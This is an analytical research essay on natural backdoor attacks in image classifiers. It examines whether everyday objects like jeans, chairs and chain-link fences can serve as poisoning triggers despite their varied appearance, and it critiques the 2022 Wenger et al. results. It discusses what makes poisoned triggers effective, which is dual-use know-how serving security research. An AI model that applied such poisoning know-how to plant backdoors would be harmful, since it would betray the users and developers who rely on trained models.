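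Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between the best and worst camera angles, and 20 between the best and worst rotations. Most of the loss disappeared with only the most favourable settings. People could still name about 95 percent of the objects.

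ObjectNet is often cited to show how much a category can vary, and it is equally evidence that ImageNet omits much of that variation. Chairs in ImageNet mostly stand upright in places where one expects a chair, and the classifiers had learned to rely on this. The result therefore partly supports the footnote, as long as the trigger only appears in pictures like those in the dataset. A backdoor experiment that takes both its training and test pictures from ImageNet will rarely include an overturned chair on a bathroom floor, so the same trigger might give very different results when tried at home.

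Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, one of the older classifiers, on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Its accuracy rose slowly, from 29 percent to 39 percent with 8 pictures per class, 45 percent with 16 and 50 percent with 64. Its feature vectors evidently contained no simple feature common to chairs in all those positions.

Newer models do have such features. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces DINOv2's successor, compares several image encoders, the parts of a model that turn a picture into a feature vector. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet.

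| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 66.4 | 20.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 10.5 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 9.4 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 80.2 | 9.1 |

The comparison is looser than the one from 2019, because the ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes. Even so, the drop in accuracy has shrunk from more than 40 points to about 10, and none of these last layers was trained on ObjectNet pictures. The photographs are the same as in 2019, so the change must come from the models. The ResNet-50 used in most of the 2022 backdoor experiments is much closer to the classifiers of the 2019 study, so it may have represented different chairs less similarly than a current model would.

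### Subtypes inside a class

Even a narrow label can cover several visually distinct groups. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) examined which pictures within one ImageNet class a classifier represents similarly. Pictures of hens fell into groups of brown, white and black birds. Pictures of the buckeye, a kind of chestnut, fell into groups by stage of growth and included whole trees as well as nuts in green hulls. The groups for polar bears reflected the surroundings, such as ice or water, so a cluster of similar pictures is not necessarily a subtype of the object.

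A classifier can be more accurate on some of these groups than on others. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) searched ImageNet classes for groups that were unusually hard or easy to classify and found significant differences in accuracy. In one class, the classifier relied too heavily on the colour of a red wolf's coat, and in a class of fish, its answers depended on whether a person was holding the fish.

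Subtypes also stand out among the errors that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues counted. For each image, they picked the difference that best matched the annotator's written comment. They divided each difference's share of the misclassified images by its share of all images. For a vision transformer with 84 percent accuracy, this ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, for objects hidden by something else, and for subtypes. If subtype were the main difference in 4 percent of all images, for example, it would be the main difference in about 8 percent of the mistakes. The model coped well with unusual poses, although pose was one of the two most common differences, so how often something varies is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes.

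More recently, *SubFlow* (2026), a paper on image generation, looked for subtypes in all 1,000 classes by clustering DINOv3's feature vectors for each class separately. It then ranked the classes by a score that combined the number of clusters with how distinct and stable they were. The fifteen lowest-ranked classes each formed one compact cluster, and the fifteen highest-ranked split into two to four. These are the extremes of the ranking, so they don't show how common either kind of class is.

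Another paper on image generation, *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026), lists ten ImageNet classes with little variety and ten with a lot. The low-variety list includes golf balls, volleyballs, pretzels and screws, which have a standard pose or appearance. The high-variety list is mostly scenes, such as valleys and restaurants, but also includes comic books and jigsaw puzzles. Websites would fit well with these last two. The spotlight, which is on the low-variety list, was also a candidate trigger in the 2022 search. None of the six candidates discussed above is on either list.

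The choice of encoder affects all such results. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) collected pairs of pictures that CLIP rated as very similar and DINO as dissimilar, and pairs with the opposite ratings. CLIP tended to group pictures by object type or by any text they contained, even when style and setting differed, while DINO put more weight on visual likeness. The comparison with LAIONet used CLIP, so it may have missed differences in appearance between objects of the same type. With DINOv3, a class may split into clusters because of visual differences that hardly matter to a classifier.

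Herzog and Wang tested several encoders on ImageNet. They took one picture and ranked the others by cosine similarity to it. Mean average precision would be 100 if pictures of the same class always ranked ahead of the rest. SigLIP 2 scored 37.9 and DINOv3 scored 57.6, so even with good current encoders, many of the pictures most similar to a given one belonged to other classes.

But larger versions of the same two encoders, with a trained last layer, classified 89.1 and 88.4 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Ranking and classification scores are on different scales, but the contrast resembles the three scattered chairs, which a simple rule could still separate from the desks.

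For ImageNet, the second premise is doubtful if "consistent" means close together in feature space. If it means sharing a feature that a model can learn, the premise holds for most classes when the object is the main subject and the model has about 1,300 labelled pictures of it. None of these measurements covers Open Images. Its broader classes should be less uniform, based on the calculation above, but how much less depends on which chairs and wheels, for example, people photographed.

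### When the object is not the subject

Most of this evidence concerns the main subject of a photograph, but a trigger usually appears in a photograph of something else. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, an earlier version of their paper, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) illustrate the jeans trigger in Open Images with photographs of skateboards, high heels, guitars, scarves and motorcycles. A guitar player's jeans may be half hidden behind the guitar, and the picture may cut them off at the knee.

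Even ObjectNet is easy in that Barbu and colleagues deliberately kept the objects near the centre of the picture and rarely let anything cover them. The surroundings still greatly affected accuracy. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeated the test with only the part of each picture inside a box around the object. Accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 percentage points across the classifiers tested, though it remained well below the level on ImageNet. For bananas it rose from 27 to 70 percent. A backdoored model has to detect the trigger without a box, in a picture where another object is larger and more central.

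Human checking also had less influence on secondary objects. Workers deciding whether a photograph belonged in the class "tiger" judged the tiger, and did not reject the picture because the fence in front of it looked unusual. The extra uniformity that Shirali and Hardt found in ImageNet may therefore not extend to fences in tiger pictures. Those fences were filtered differently, by machine-made labels that contain errors of their own.

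But a secondary object can also be more uniform than a main subject. In a photograph of a skateboarder, the jeans are on a person, usually upright and seen from the outside. Photographs with jeans as the main subject can show them folded on a shelf, hanging on a line or so close up that only a pocket is visible. A doormat with a dog on it is nearly always flat on the floor. The search for natural triggers favours objects that often appear beside certain others, and these pairings may limit how much the trigger's appearance varies.

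Which effect is stronger probably differs between triggers, and similarity scores for whole photographs can't show which it is. It would be better to cut the jeans out of the pictures of guitars, motorcycles and skateboards, and compare the cut-outs using the model that the backdoor will use. Comparing within each group as well as between groups would show whether jeans beside a guitar resemble jeans beside a motorcycle. Torralba and Efros used cut-outs of cars in 2011 to tell datasets apart, not to measure how much the cars within one dataset varied.

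## How variation within a category could weaken a trigger

Such a comparison might show that the jeans in a dataset look very different from one another. This would count against jeans as a trigger only if a trigger category needs consistent instances, which is the argument's first premise. Whether that premise is true depends on how well a model generalizes from the jeans in the poisoned images to new pairs.

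### What one poisoned image teaches about another

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength $s(k)$ as the gain in $g(k)$, the average score on unseen images with the feature, when the number of training images with the feature rises from $k$ to $k+1$. This definition applies to chairs as well as to red squares. They call the training images with the feature its *support*. The support of an edited mark is normally the set of poisoned images, but the support of a chair feature also includes every clean picture with an unlabelled chair.

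In the red square experiment, the researchers poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The score on triggered images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images, while the score on clean images hardly changed. With 5 percent poisoned, the score on triggered images had already levelled off. Models trained on random halves of that dataset saw about 1,250 poisoned images each, and a few more or fewer made no difference. When the researchers trained on only 30 percent of the data, extra poisoned images made a difference again.

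The red square looks the same in every picture, so whatever a model learns from one copy applies to the rest. At the other extreme, imagine a category with $K$ equally common subtypes, where pictures of one subtype teach the model nothing about the others. If $h(k)$ is the curve for a single subtype, then

$$g(k) \approx h(k/K), \qquad s(k) \approx \frac{1}{K}\, s_h(k/K),$$

where $s_h$ is the strength of the single subtype. Suppose 100 pictures of office chairs are enough for an attack success rate of 90 percent. A category with five such subtypes would need 500 pictures to do as well, which is every trigger picture in a ten-class dataset that just meets the 2022 paper's minimum. Real chairs mostly share legs and a seat, so the cost should fall somewhere between 100 and 500.

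On this account, variation within a category means that a trigger needs more pictures to work, but it doesn't limit the trigger's success unless the dataset has too few pictures to represent the rarer subtypes well.

Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, derive a formula for what one example contributes. They study kernel regression, a simplified model that fits labels with a fixed set of features. A trigger shifts the feature vector of the picture that contains it. Let $u$ be this shift for one poisoned training picture and $v$ the shift for a test picture, leaving out of both any part that lies in directions the clean pictures already span. If a score of +1 means the target label and −1 the original label, the poisoned picture raises the test picture's score from −1 by about $2A$, where

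$$A = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

When the two shifts have the same length, $A$ is their cosine similarity. If the angle between the shifts is less than 60 degrees, the score becomes positive and the label changes.

Suppose three chairs cause shifts at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, like the directions in the earlier two-dimensional example. One poisoned picture of the first chair raises the second chair's score to +0.53, so the backdoor works on it. The third chair's score only reaches −0.65, so that chair keeps its original label.

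The formula is an approximation for small shifts. Hayase and Oh were also concerned that even an identical pattern can cause different shifts in different pictures, which is another source of misalignment. Using a different chair each time should add to that misalignment.

Ordinary image classifiers also depend on likeness between training and test pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 models on random 70 percent samples of ImageNet, so they could compare models that had seen a given training picture with models that hadn't. They looked for unusual training pictures, ones that a model was much more likely to label correctly if it had trained on them, and checked whether each also helped with any test picture of the same class. In 1,641 pairs of training and test pictures, training on the first raised the chance of labeling the second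 correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

These pairs included 1,462 test pictures, of which 1,298 depended that strongly on only one training picture. The two pictures in a pair usually looked clearly alike. Similarly, a chair with an odd design in the poisoned set might help the backdoor mainly with other chairs of that design. But the 1,462 pictures made up less than 3 percent of the test set. For most pictures, no single training example mattered this much, presumably because the model could learn the same thing from many others.

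### A margin and a radius

Feng and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a backdoor to keep working when the triggered images are scattered around their average feature vector. The margin $\gamma$ is the target label's score at that average minus the highest score of any other label there. The radius $r$ is the distance from the average within which most of the triggered images lie. Moving a distance $d$ changes any score by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is a constant.

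An image at distance $r$ from the average can have a target score that is lower by $Lr$ and a rival score that is higher by $Lr$. The target label therefore still wins if

$$\gamma > 2Lr.$$

If 95 percent of the triggered images lie within the radius, the attack success rate is at least 95 percent.

With a margin of 4 and $L = 1$, a radius of 1.5 can reduce the margin by at most 3, so the condition guarantees success. A radius of 3 could reduce it by 6, so the condition no longer guarantees success. The trigger may still work, because the condition assumes the worst case, in which images scatter straight towards the rival label. If chairs were spread out to a radius of 3, but mostly in directions that barely affect the gap between the two scores, nearly all of them would still get the target label.

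Feng and colleagues derived the condition for one digital trigger placed on many images, but the argument doesn't depend on why the vectors are scattered, so it also applies to different chairs. They also extend the condition to versions of a trigger that the model never saw in training. If the average vector for a new version lies at distance $a$ from the average for the trained version, and the new version's images have radius $r$, the condition becomes $\gamma > 2L(a+r)$.

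An unfamiliar subtype fits this description. Suppose the margin is still 4, $L$ is still 1, and each subtype has a radius of 1. If the poisoned images show only office chairs, the guarantee extends to a subtype whose average is 0.5 away but not to one whose average is 2 away.

The published results aren't enough to check the condition for a real set of chairs, because Feng and colleagues did not estimate $L$ in their experiments. They also assume that training has produced a compact group of triggered images with a positive margin, but note that poisoning doesn't always do this.

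They did test how well a backdoor carries over to unseen versions of its trigger. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with one version of a digital trigger in 1 percent of the images, then measured the attack's success rate with other versions. Their *trigger generalization gap* is the success rate of the trained version minus the average success rate of unseen versions, or zero if the unseen ones do better. In the table, "same subspace" means the pattern differed from the trained one only along a restricted set of directions.

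| Version of the trigger at test time | Attack success rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained version | 99.5 | |
| Unseen, aligned with it in feature space | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Unseen, random in the same subspace, screened by features | 93.5 | 6.0 |
| Unseen, evenly spaced in the same subspace | 91.4 | 8.1 |
| Unseen, random in the same subspace | 75.0 | 24.5 |
| Unseen, outside the subspace | 10.1 | 89.4 |

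The best evidence that features matter is the difference between 75.0 percent for random versions and 93.5 percent when the researchers kept only random versions with feature vectors close to the trained trigger's. Feng and colleagues conclude that a new version doesn't need similar pixels to work. The evenly spaced versions complicate this a little, because they did almost as well as the screened ones, and the paper lists them with a limit on the size of the change but no screening by features. Part of the loss among random versions may come from changes that were too large.

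These are all variations on one faint pattern, and they differ much less than a throne and a folding stool do. But the model trained on only one version, whereas a model with a natural backdoor trains on hundreds of different chairs. The 10.1 percent result, about chance for ten classes, therefore suggests that a trigger could fail on subtypes missing from the poisoned images. It does not predict how well chairs in general would work as triggers.

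### Common and rare subtypes

As with the yellow pencils earlier, an average success rate can hide subtypes on which a backdoor mostly fails. Suppose 70 percent of the chairs in the test images belong to subtypes that are well represented in training, and the trigger works on 90 percent of those. The other 30 percent belong to rare subtypes, and it works on 20 percent of them. The overall rate is

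$$0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 20 = 69 \text{ percent}.$$

Chairs could work as a trigger 69 percent of the time on average because every chair works at that rate, or because some chairs work more often than others. This figure is invented, but it is close to the 68 percent average that Wenger and colleagues report for Open Images, which could have arisen in either way.

In the mixture, perfect success on the common subtypes would raise the average by only 7 points, while perfect success on the rare ones would raise it by 24, so adding more pictures of ordinary dining chairs would barely help. In the uniform case, no group of chairs is especially difficult, so the failures are more likely to come from something that affects all of them, such as blur or too low an injection rate.

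Ordinary classifiers also do badly on subtypes they haven't seen, which makes a rate of 20 percent for rare subtypes less surprising. In *BREEDS*, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. Accuracy fell by more than 30 percent in most cases. People who did a version of the task lost very little accuracy, even though they saw only groups of example pictures and not the class names. Their task was easier because they chose between two classes at a time, but the comparison shows that subtypes can look alike to people and still be hard for a model to group together.

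*BREEDS* tested models on subtypes that were absent from training. How often this happens with a natural trigger depends on how many rare designs there are. If a design makes up a share $p$ of all chairs, the chance that none of $m$ randomly chosen chair pictures shows it is $(1-p)^m$. With 500 pictures, the chance of missing a design is 0.7 percent if its share is 1 percent, and 37 percent if its share is 0.2 percent. If 150 designs with a 0.2 percent share each made up 30 percent of all chairs, about 11 percent of the chairs in the test images would have a design that the model had never seen as a trigger.

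Feldman and Zhang give a similar explanation for why networks memorise unusual images. They suggest that image collections contain many small groups, each so rare that the model has only one or two examples to learn from. By their measure, networks at least moderately memorised about 32 percent of ImageNet's training images. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. So the rare images carry useful information, but on average only a little more than the others.

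### Results from statistical theory

Several papers analyse backdoors mathematically, and all of them simplify the trigger to the same shift in every poisoned image. They therefore can't show how much variation between instances matters, but they clarify what else a trigger needs.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on the errors of a backdoored model. In their analysis, an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the shift the trigger causes in an input, and the distribution of the clean data. The shift is more effective if it moves poisoned inputs to where clean inputs are rare. For a given size, it works best in the direction where the clean data vary least. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift in that direction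 is enough.

This supports the other condition in the repaired argument, that clean images should rarely have the trigger's feature. Among pictures of dogs, a chain-link fence may shift the feature vector in a direction in which clean pictures hardly vary. A chair does not do this among pictures of stools and benches, because the clean pictures already vary in how chair-like they are. Chairs could therefore be worse triggers than fences even if all chairs were identical.

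Wang and colleagues also found that a larger shift makes a backdoor more successful. When they raised the pixel value of a square patch from 15 to 30 on CIFAR-10, success on triggered images rose from 87 to 99 percent. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In its analysis, success peaks at a moderate trigger strength and then declines, and a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved the same way.

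The difference is that Wang and colleagues made the trigger stronger in both training and testing, while Flynn and colleagues changed it only in training. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to fit that the model can fit them with only a small weight on the trigger's direction. That weight is too small for a weaker trigger to work at test time.

An object category contains both strong and weak examples. A chair may fill half the frame in one picture, while in another only a leg shows behind a dog. From poisoned images with large, clear chairs, the model may learn less about half-hidden ones than the number of those images suggests. This extrapolates from a four-pixel mark to variation in a chair's size and visibility, which is separate from variation in its design.

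In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compare models with fixed features to models that learn new ones. With fixed features, the poisoned images affect the model only through their average shift. Success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the class under attack and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. If the poisoned share is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be ten times as strong to be equally successful.

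The result allows a rough estimate for varied objects, although the paper doesn't make one. If each chair causes a shift of length 1, and the mean cosine similarity between two chairs' shifts is $\bar{s}$, then with many chairs the average shift has a squared length of about $\bar{s}$, because the parts that differ mostly cancel out. At a mean similarity of 0.5, the attacker would need about twice as many poisoned images as with an identical trigger, and at 0.1 about ten times as many. This estimate leaves out the noise that the scattered parts add, so the true number could be higher.

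For a model that learns its features, success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$ instead, so a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong offsets the same hundredfold reduction in $\pi$. The model builds a detector that responds to the square of the shift along the trigger's direction. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1 percent of one class poisoned, this detector raised the attack success rate from 15 to 97 percent. It is unclear whether an attack using varied chairs would benefit as much, because the shifts they cause don't share a single direction that the detector could match.

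### Why varied instances may still work

The strength of a trigger also depends on what the model had learned before the attack, which the calculations so far mostly ignore. Wenger and colleagues began with a network that had already learned to give one label to ImageNet's varied pictures of jeans, so it must have had some feature that these pictures share. Poisoned training only had to connect this feature to the target label, which is much easier than learning the feature from scratch. In the formula for single examples, the cosines would be high from the start, so training on one picture of jeans would considerably affect the model's output on others. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise obtained trigger-like effects from hats and a tennis ball, which are ordinary features of photographs.

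Feldman and Zhang found some support for this in a second experiment, on CIFAR-100. They trained a network once on the full dataset, kept its features and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. The influence of individual unusual pictures mostly disappeared, which suggests that a network depends on near-lookalikes when it learns features, and much less when it learns to attach labels to existing features. But the network had already been trained on the pictures left out of each subset, so its features may already have reflected them. A natural backdoor in ImageNet has the same advantage when training starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, but a backdoor in Open Images does not.

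Pretraining only helps with distinctions that the original labels encouraged, and these aren't always the ones a trigger needs. "Blue jean" is one ImageNet class, so the network learns to represent different jeans similarly. Folding chairs, barber chairs and thrones are separate classes, so it learns to tell them apart. It may still represent what they have in common, since confusing a throne with a folding chair is a smaller mistake than confusing it with a fish, but the labels don't require this. Pretraining also teaches the network to name the main subject of a photograph, and the doormat under a dog contributes little to that.

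*BREEDS* gives another reason for caution, because retraining the last layer on pictures of the new subtypes recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Even with correct labels, the features that had been enough for the original subtypes were less suitable for the new ones. However, these networks dated from 2020 or earlier and were trained on only part of ImageNet. Current encoders handle unfamiliar views of objects much better, as their ObjectNet scores show.

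The other part of the counter-argument is that variety in the poisoned images can help. In the example with three chairs, a poisoned picture of the chair at 0 degrees left the one at 80 degrees with a score of −0.65. Adding a second poisoned picture of an almost identical chair, at 10 degrees, raises the score only to −0.48. If the second chair is at 40 degrees instead, the score rises to +0.06, barely enough to change the label. A varied poisoned set covers more of the category, so removing odd chairs to make the set more consistent could make the backdoor worse at recognising odd chairs later.

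Neural networks may also carry the influence of an example further than simpler models do. Hayase and Oh compared two kinds of kernel regression, one that imitates a very wide neural network and one in which influence fades quickly with distance. They spread clean examples along a line of positions from −100 to 100 and placed one poisoned example in the middle. The trigger changed the label of every test point in the model that imitates a network, but of only one in the other model. Because the trigger shifted every point in the same way, the positions represent differences in the rest of the picture. The experiment therefore explains how a chair could work as a trigger against a new background, but not how one kind of chair could stand in for another.

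Experiments with deliberately varied triggers have produced very high success rates. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) used triggers whose pattern and position varied between images. The backdoor worked on every triggered test image, and accuracy on clean images was 99 percent. Making the triggers more random did not reduce either figure. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) tested a defence against several kinds of attack, including some whose triggers adapt to each image and some whose triggers are meaningful objects or attributes. Without the defence, success rates reached 98 percent.

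These results are further evidence that the instances of a trigger don't have to look nearly the same. They are less informative about everyday objects, because the same automatic procedure produced the dynamic triggers for training and testing. Such a procedure can supply as many examples as the model needs, covering the full range it will meet later, while a photo collection may have hundreds of dining chairs and only one hammock chair.

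A rule loose enough to include thrones, beanbags and folding chairs will probably also include some stools, which makes stools in the clean images a bigger problem. Chain-link fences look much alike, so they don't need such a loose rule. If pretraining is what lets a model cope with varied instances, training the same backdoor from random initial parameters should weaken chair or jeans triggers considerably more than fence triggers.

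## What the 2022 natural-backdoor experiments show

Wenger and colleagues built backdoors with jeans, chairs, wheels, doormats and chain-link fences as triggers, and their footnote cites the results as showing that instances of an object look fairly consistent. All the networks they report on started from ImageNet training rather than random initial parameters.

### How the search finds triggers

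The search represents each kind of object as a point in a network, or graph. A link joins two points if the objects appear together in at least 15 photographs, and the link's weight is the number of those photographs. In an example from Open Images, links join jeans to guitars, motorcycles, scarves, skateboards and high heels, with weights from 81 to 268.

A useful trigger appears beside many other kinds of object, and does so often. Wenger and colleagues look for such objects with four measures of *centrality*, or how well connected a point is within a network. Degree adds up a point's links. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with points that are themselves well connected, and closeness is higher for points with short routes to all the others. Betweenness, which they used for their main results, counts how many of the shortest routes between other pairs of points pass through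 a given point. Each measure has a weighted and an unweighted version.

The search then selects which classes to attack. If the trigger is jeans and the attacked classes include both motorcycles and helmets, many poisoned pictures of motorcycles would also show a helmet, so the model might associate helmets as well as jeans with the target label. To avoid this, the search looks for the largest group of classes that are all linked to the trigger but not to each other, known as a *maximum independent set*. Finding the largest group exactly takes too long on big graphs, so the search uses an approximation.

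If someone replaced half the chairs in Open Images with beanbags and kept the label "chair", the graph would stay the same and the search would return the same trigger.

The later filters are not based on appearance either. Wenger and colleagues kept a trigger only if it could affect at least five classes, each with at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned images. They also removed triggers related to people, such as "human eye" and "woman", because people appear in so many photographs that they would set off the backdoor by accident. With unweighted betweenness, fifteen ImageNet triggers and four Open Images triggers remained. The ImageNet list includes hay, corn and velvet, which have a fairly regular texture, as well as wigs, pillows and T-shirts, which come in many forms.

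### Accuracy and attack success

In most experiments, Wenger and colleagues used ten classes with at least 250 clean images each and an injection rate of 0.2. At that rate, a dataset with 2,500 clean images has 625 poisoned ones, drawn from all ten classes. They averaged the main results over three triggers from each collection and three target labels for each trigger.

| | Open Images (%) | ImageNet (%) |
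|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a backdoor | 79 ± 2 | 81 ± 2 |
| Clean accuracy with a backdoor | 72 ± 1 | 70 ± 3 |
| Attack success without a backdoor | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Attack success with a backdoor | 68 ± 3 | 58 ± 10 |

The backdoors work on about two-thirds of the Open Images pictures and three-fifths of the ImageNet ones. They reduce clean accuracy by 7 points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. Wenger and colleagues call this a small decrease, but a user with a strict accuracy threshold might notice it.

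Part of the attack success could come from a general bias toward the target label. If the target label is one of the ten classes, it belongs to 28 percent of the training images (the poisoned 20 percent plus its own 8 percent), while every other label belongs to 8 percent. The model may therefore default to the target label when a cluttered picture is hard to classify, even if it has learned nothing about the trigger. The published results don't include the share of clean test images given the target label, which would show how often this happens. But clean accuracy was 72 percent on Open Images, so the model wrongly gave the target label to at most 28 percent of clean images there, and to at most 30 percent on ImageNet. Attack success is about twice that or more, so this bias is unlikely to explain most of it.

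Wenger and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacked classes could overlap. Clean accuracy fell to 58 percent on Open Images and 59 percent on ImageNet. Attack success fell slightly on Open Images, to 63 percent, but rose on ImageNet from 58 to 71 percent. Wenger and colleagues defend the independent set by arguing that it gives a higher sum of clean accuracy and attack success. This is true for Open Images (140 versus 121) but not for ImageNet (128 versus 130).

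The rise on ImageNet is within the reported spreads, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the choice of attacked classes can change attack success by 13 points with no deliberate change to the trigger objects. Success rates from these experiments are therefore a poor measure of how similar the triggers look.

Further tests used only the jeans trigger. The choice of network made a considerable difference.

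| Network | Open Images: clean accuracy (%) | Open Images: attack success (%) | ImageNet: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 75 | 72 | 71 |
| DenseNet | 74 | 67 | 71 | 64 |
| VGG16 | 69 | 69 | 66 | 62 |
| Inception | 70 | 61 | 68 | 59 |

Within each collection the jeans are the same for every network, yet attack success varies across networks by 14 points on Open Images and 12 on ImageNet. At least some of the failures must therefore depend on the features a network extracts, and a better network might succeed with jeans on which Inception failed. The backdoor worked on all four networks, so the jeans have something in common that doesn't depend on one network's design, although it may have helped that all four had already learned the class "blue jean" from ImageNet.

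Raising the injection rate from 0.01 to 0.3 increased attack success, as expected. It also increased clean accuracy, which is more surprising because the poisoned images are all mislabeled. One possible reason is that a model trained with only a few poisoned images doesn't learn which feature they share, so it associates other features with the target label and mislabels clean images that have those features.

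The backdoor became weaker when Wenger and colleagues added classes that had no poisoned images. With five extra classes, the jeans trigger worked 68 percent of the time on Open Images and 64 percent on ImageNet. With ten, the rates were 63 and 58 percent. These runs used slightly fewer images per class than the standard ones and an injection rate of 0.185, and the researchers suggest that better training settings would help. Still, twenty classes are few for an image classifier, and each new class adds clean images that may contain something similar to the trigger.

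### Results for individual triggers

Jeans are the only trigger with separate accuracy figures, and they may be one of the better ones. On ImageNet, jeans succeeded 71 percent of the time with ResNet-50, while the average for jeans, chain-link fences and doormats was 58 percent. If the two figures come from comparable runs, fences and doormats must have averaged

$$\frac{3 \times 58 - 71}{2} \approx 52 \text{ percent}.$$

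The same calculation gives about 65 percent for wheels and chairs on Open Images.

Both estimates are inferences, and the reported spreads fit only the one for ImageNet. Success rates of 71, 51.5 and 51.5 percent have a standard deviation of about 9, close to the reported 10. For Open Images, rates of 75, 64.5 and 64.5 percent have a standard deviation of about 5, but the reported spread is only 3. The clean accuracy for jeans, 77 percent, is also hard to reconcile with the reported average of 72 ± 1. Either the spreads measure something other than differences between triggers, or jeans did worse in the runs behind the average than in the comparison of networks. On their project page, Wenger and colleagues name a script for reproducing the results by centrality measure, but they show only averages there too.

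If the ImageNet estimate is roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that uniform objects make the best triggers. Chain-link fence probably looks the most uniform of the triggers tested. Fences could have matched the 71 percent success rate for jeans only if doormats had succeeded just 32 percent of the time. If the reported 10-point spread describes differences between triggers, fences and doormats each succeeded between about 45 and 60 percent of the time, which puts fences well below jeans. Blur, wrong labels or other problems unrelated to the design of fences may have lowered their success rate, but a uniform look evidently wouldn't have been enough to make up for such problems.

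It is also unclear why chain-link fence is one of the three triggers behind the averages. Wenger and colleagues say they used the three most central by betweenness, but chain-link fence is on none of the eight lists of ImageNet candidates in their appendix, which cover all four measures, weighted and unweighted. "Website" and "plastic bag" are on most of them. The lists may come from a search with different settings. If they don't, an average that included websites, which vary far more than fences, could have been quite different.

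The Open Images results contain one weak hint that variety in a trigger's appearance does little harm. Attack success and clean accuracy appeared highest for the triggers found using closeness, and the only candidates listed for that measure are sunglasses and dresses, which come in almost any colour, length and cut. But Wenger and colleagues found so few attackable classes using closeness that they had to use datasets with six and seven classes instead of ten, which makes the task easier. The results are also averaged, so we can't tell whether dresses did as well as sunglasses.

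### The comparison with a sticker

For comparison with a trigger that always looks the same, Wenger and colleagues use the yellow smiley sticker from their 2020 study. At the same injection rate of 0.2, they report an attack success rate of 84 percent and clean accuracy of 89 percent for the sticker. Its attack success rate is 16 points above the average for Open Images and 26 above the average for ImageNet. Variation in the trigger objects may not explain the whole gap, because Wenger and colleagues mention other differences between the datasets. The sticker dataset was smaller, with nine classes and 120 images per class, its classes were all simple household objects, and its makers assembled it by hand with considerable effort.

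The 84 percent attack success rate is in doubt. Wenger and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment in their 2020 study, since the sticker, the number of classes and the number of clean images per class all match the later description. In the main text, they report that attack success and clean accuracy both settle above 90 percent once the injection rate reaches 0.1. In the supplement, they report around 90 percent for both at rates above 0.05. A clean accuracy of 89 percent fits the supplement, but an attack success rate of 84 percent fits neither version well.

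A different way of counting explains very little of the gap between 84 and 90 percent. In the 2020 face experiments, models without a backdoor had an attack success rate of about 10 percent, presumably because the test included people whose correct label was the target label. The 2022 rate without a backdoor is 0. If the sticker test also included the target class, leaving it out would reduce the 90 percent rate only to about 89. The lower figure could come from a new run with another network or other target labels, but the 2022 paper mentions no such run. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but with either figure the sticker is between 16 and 32 points ahead of the averages for the natural triggers.

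The sticker experiment also used VGG16, while the natural averages come from ResNet-50. With VGG16, the jeans trigger reached 69 percent on Open Images and 62 percent on ImageNet, so the gap between the sticker and jeans on the same network is 15 to 28 points.

A more serious problem is that the clean pictures in the sticker experiment came from ImageNet, while Wenger and colleagues photographed the objects with stickers themselves, using whatever backpacks and mugs they had around them. Classifiers are good at telling where a picture came from, as Torralba and Efros showed with cars, so a model could recognise many of the poisoned images by the camera, the room or the particular mug. The test pictures with stickers shared these clues, so the model could give them the attacker's target label without using the sticker.

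The experiment apparently included no photographs of the same mugs in the same rooms without a sticker, which would have shown how much these clues mattered. In the natural datasets, clean and poisoned pictures come from the same collection, so a model has fewer such clues. The sticker may therefore have worked better than jeans partly because its photographs were home-made, while those of jeans came from ImageNet.

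The same doubt applies to a comparison of how many poisoned images each trigger needed. The sticker had reached its highest success rate by an injection rate of 0.1, which means 120 poisoned images alongside 1,080 clean ones. The standard natural datasets had at least 625 poisoned images and lower success rates. A varied category should need more examples than a sticker, but the model could also have learned quickly from the sticker images because a few familiar rooms are easy to recognise.

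### Detecting varied triggers

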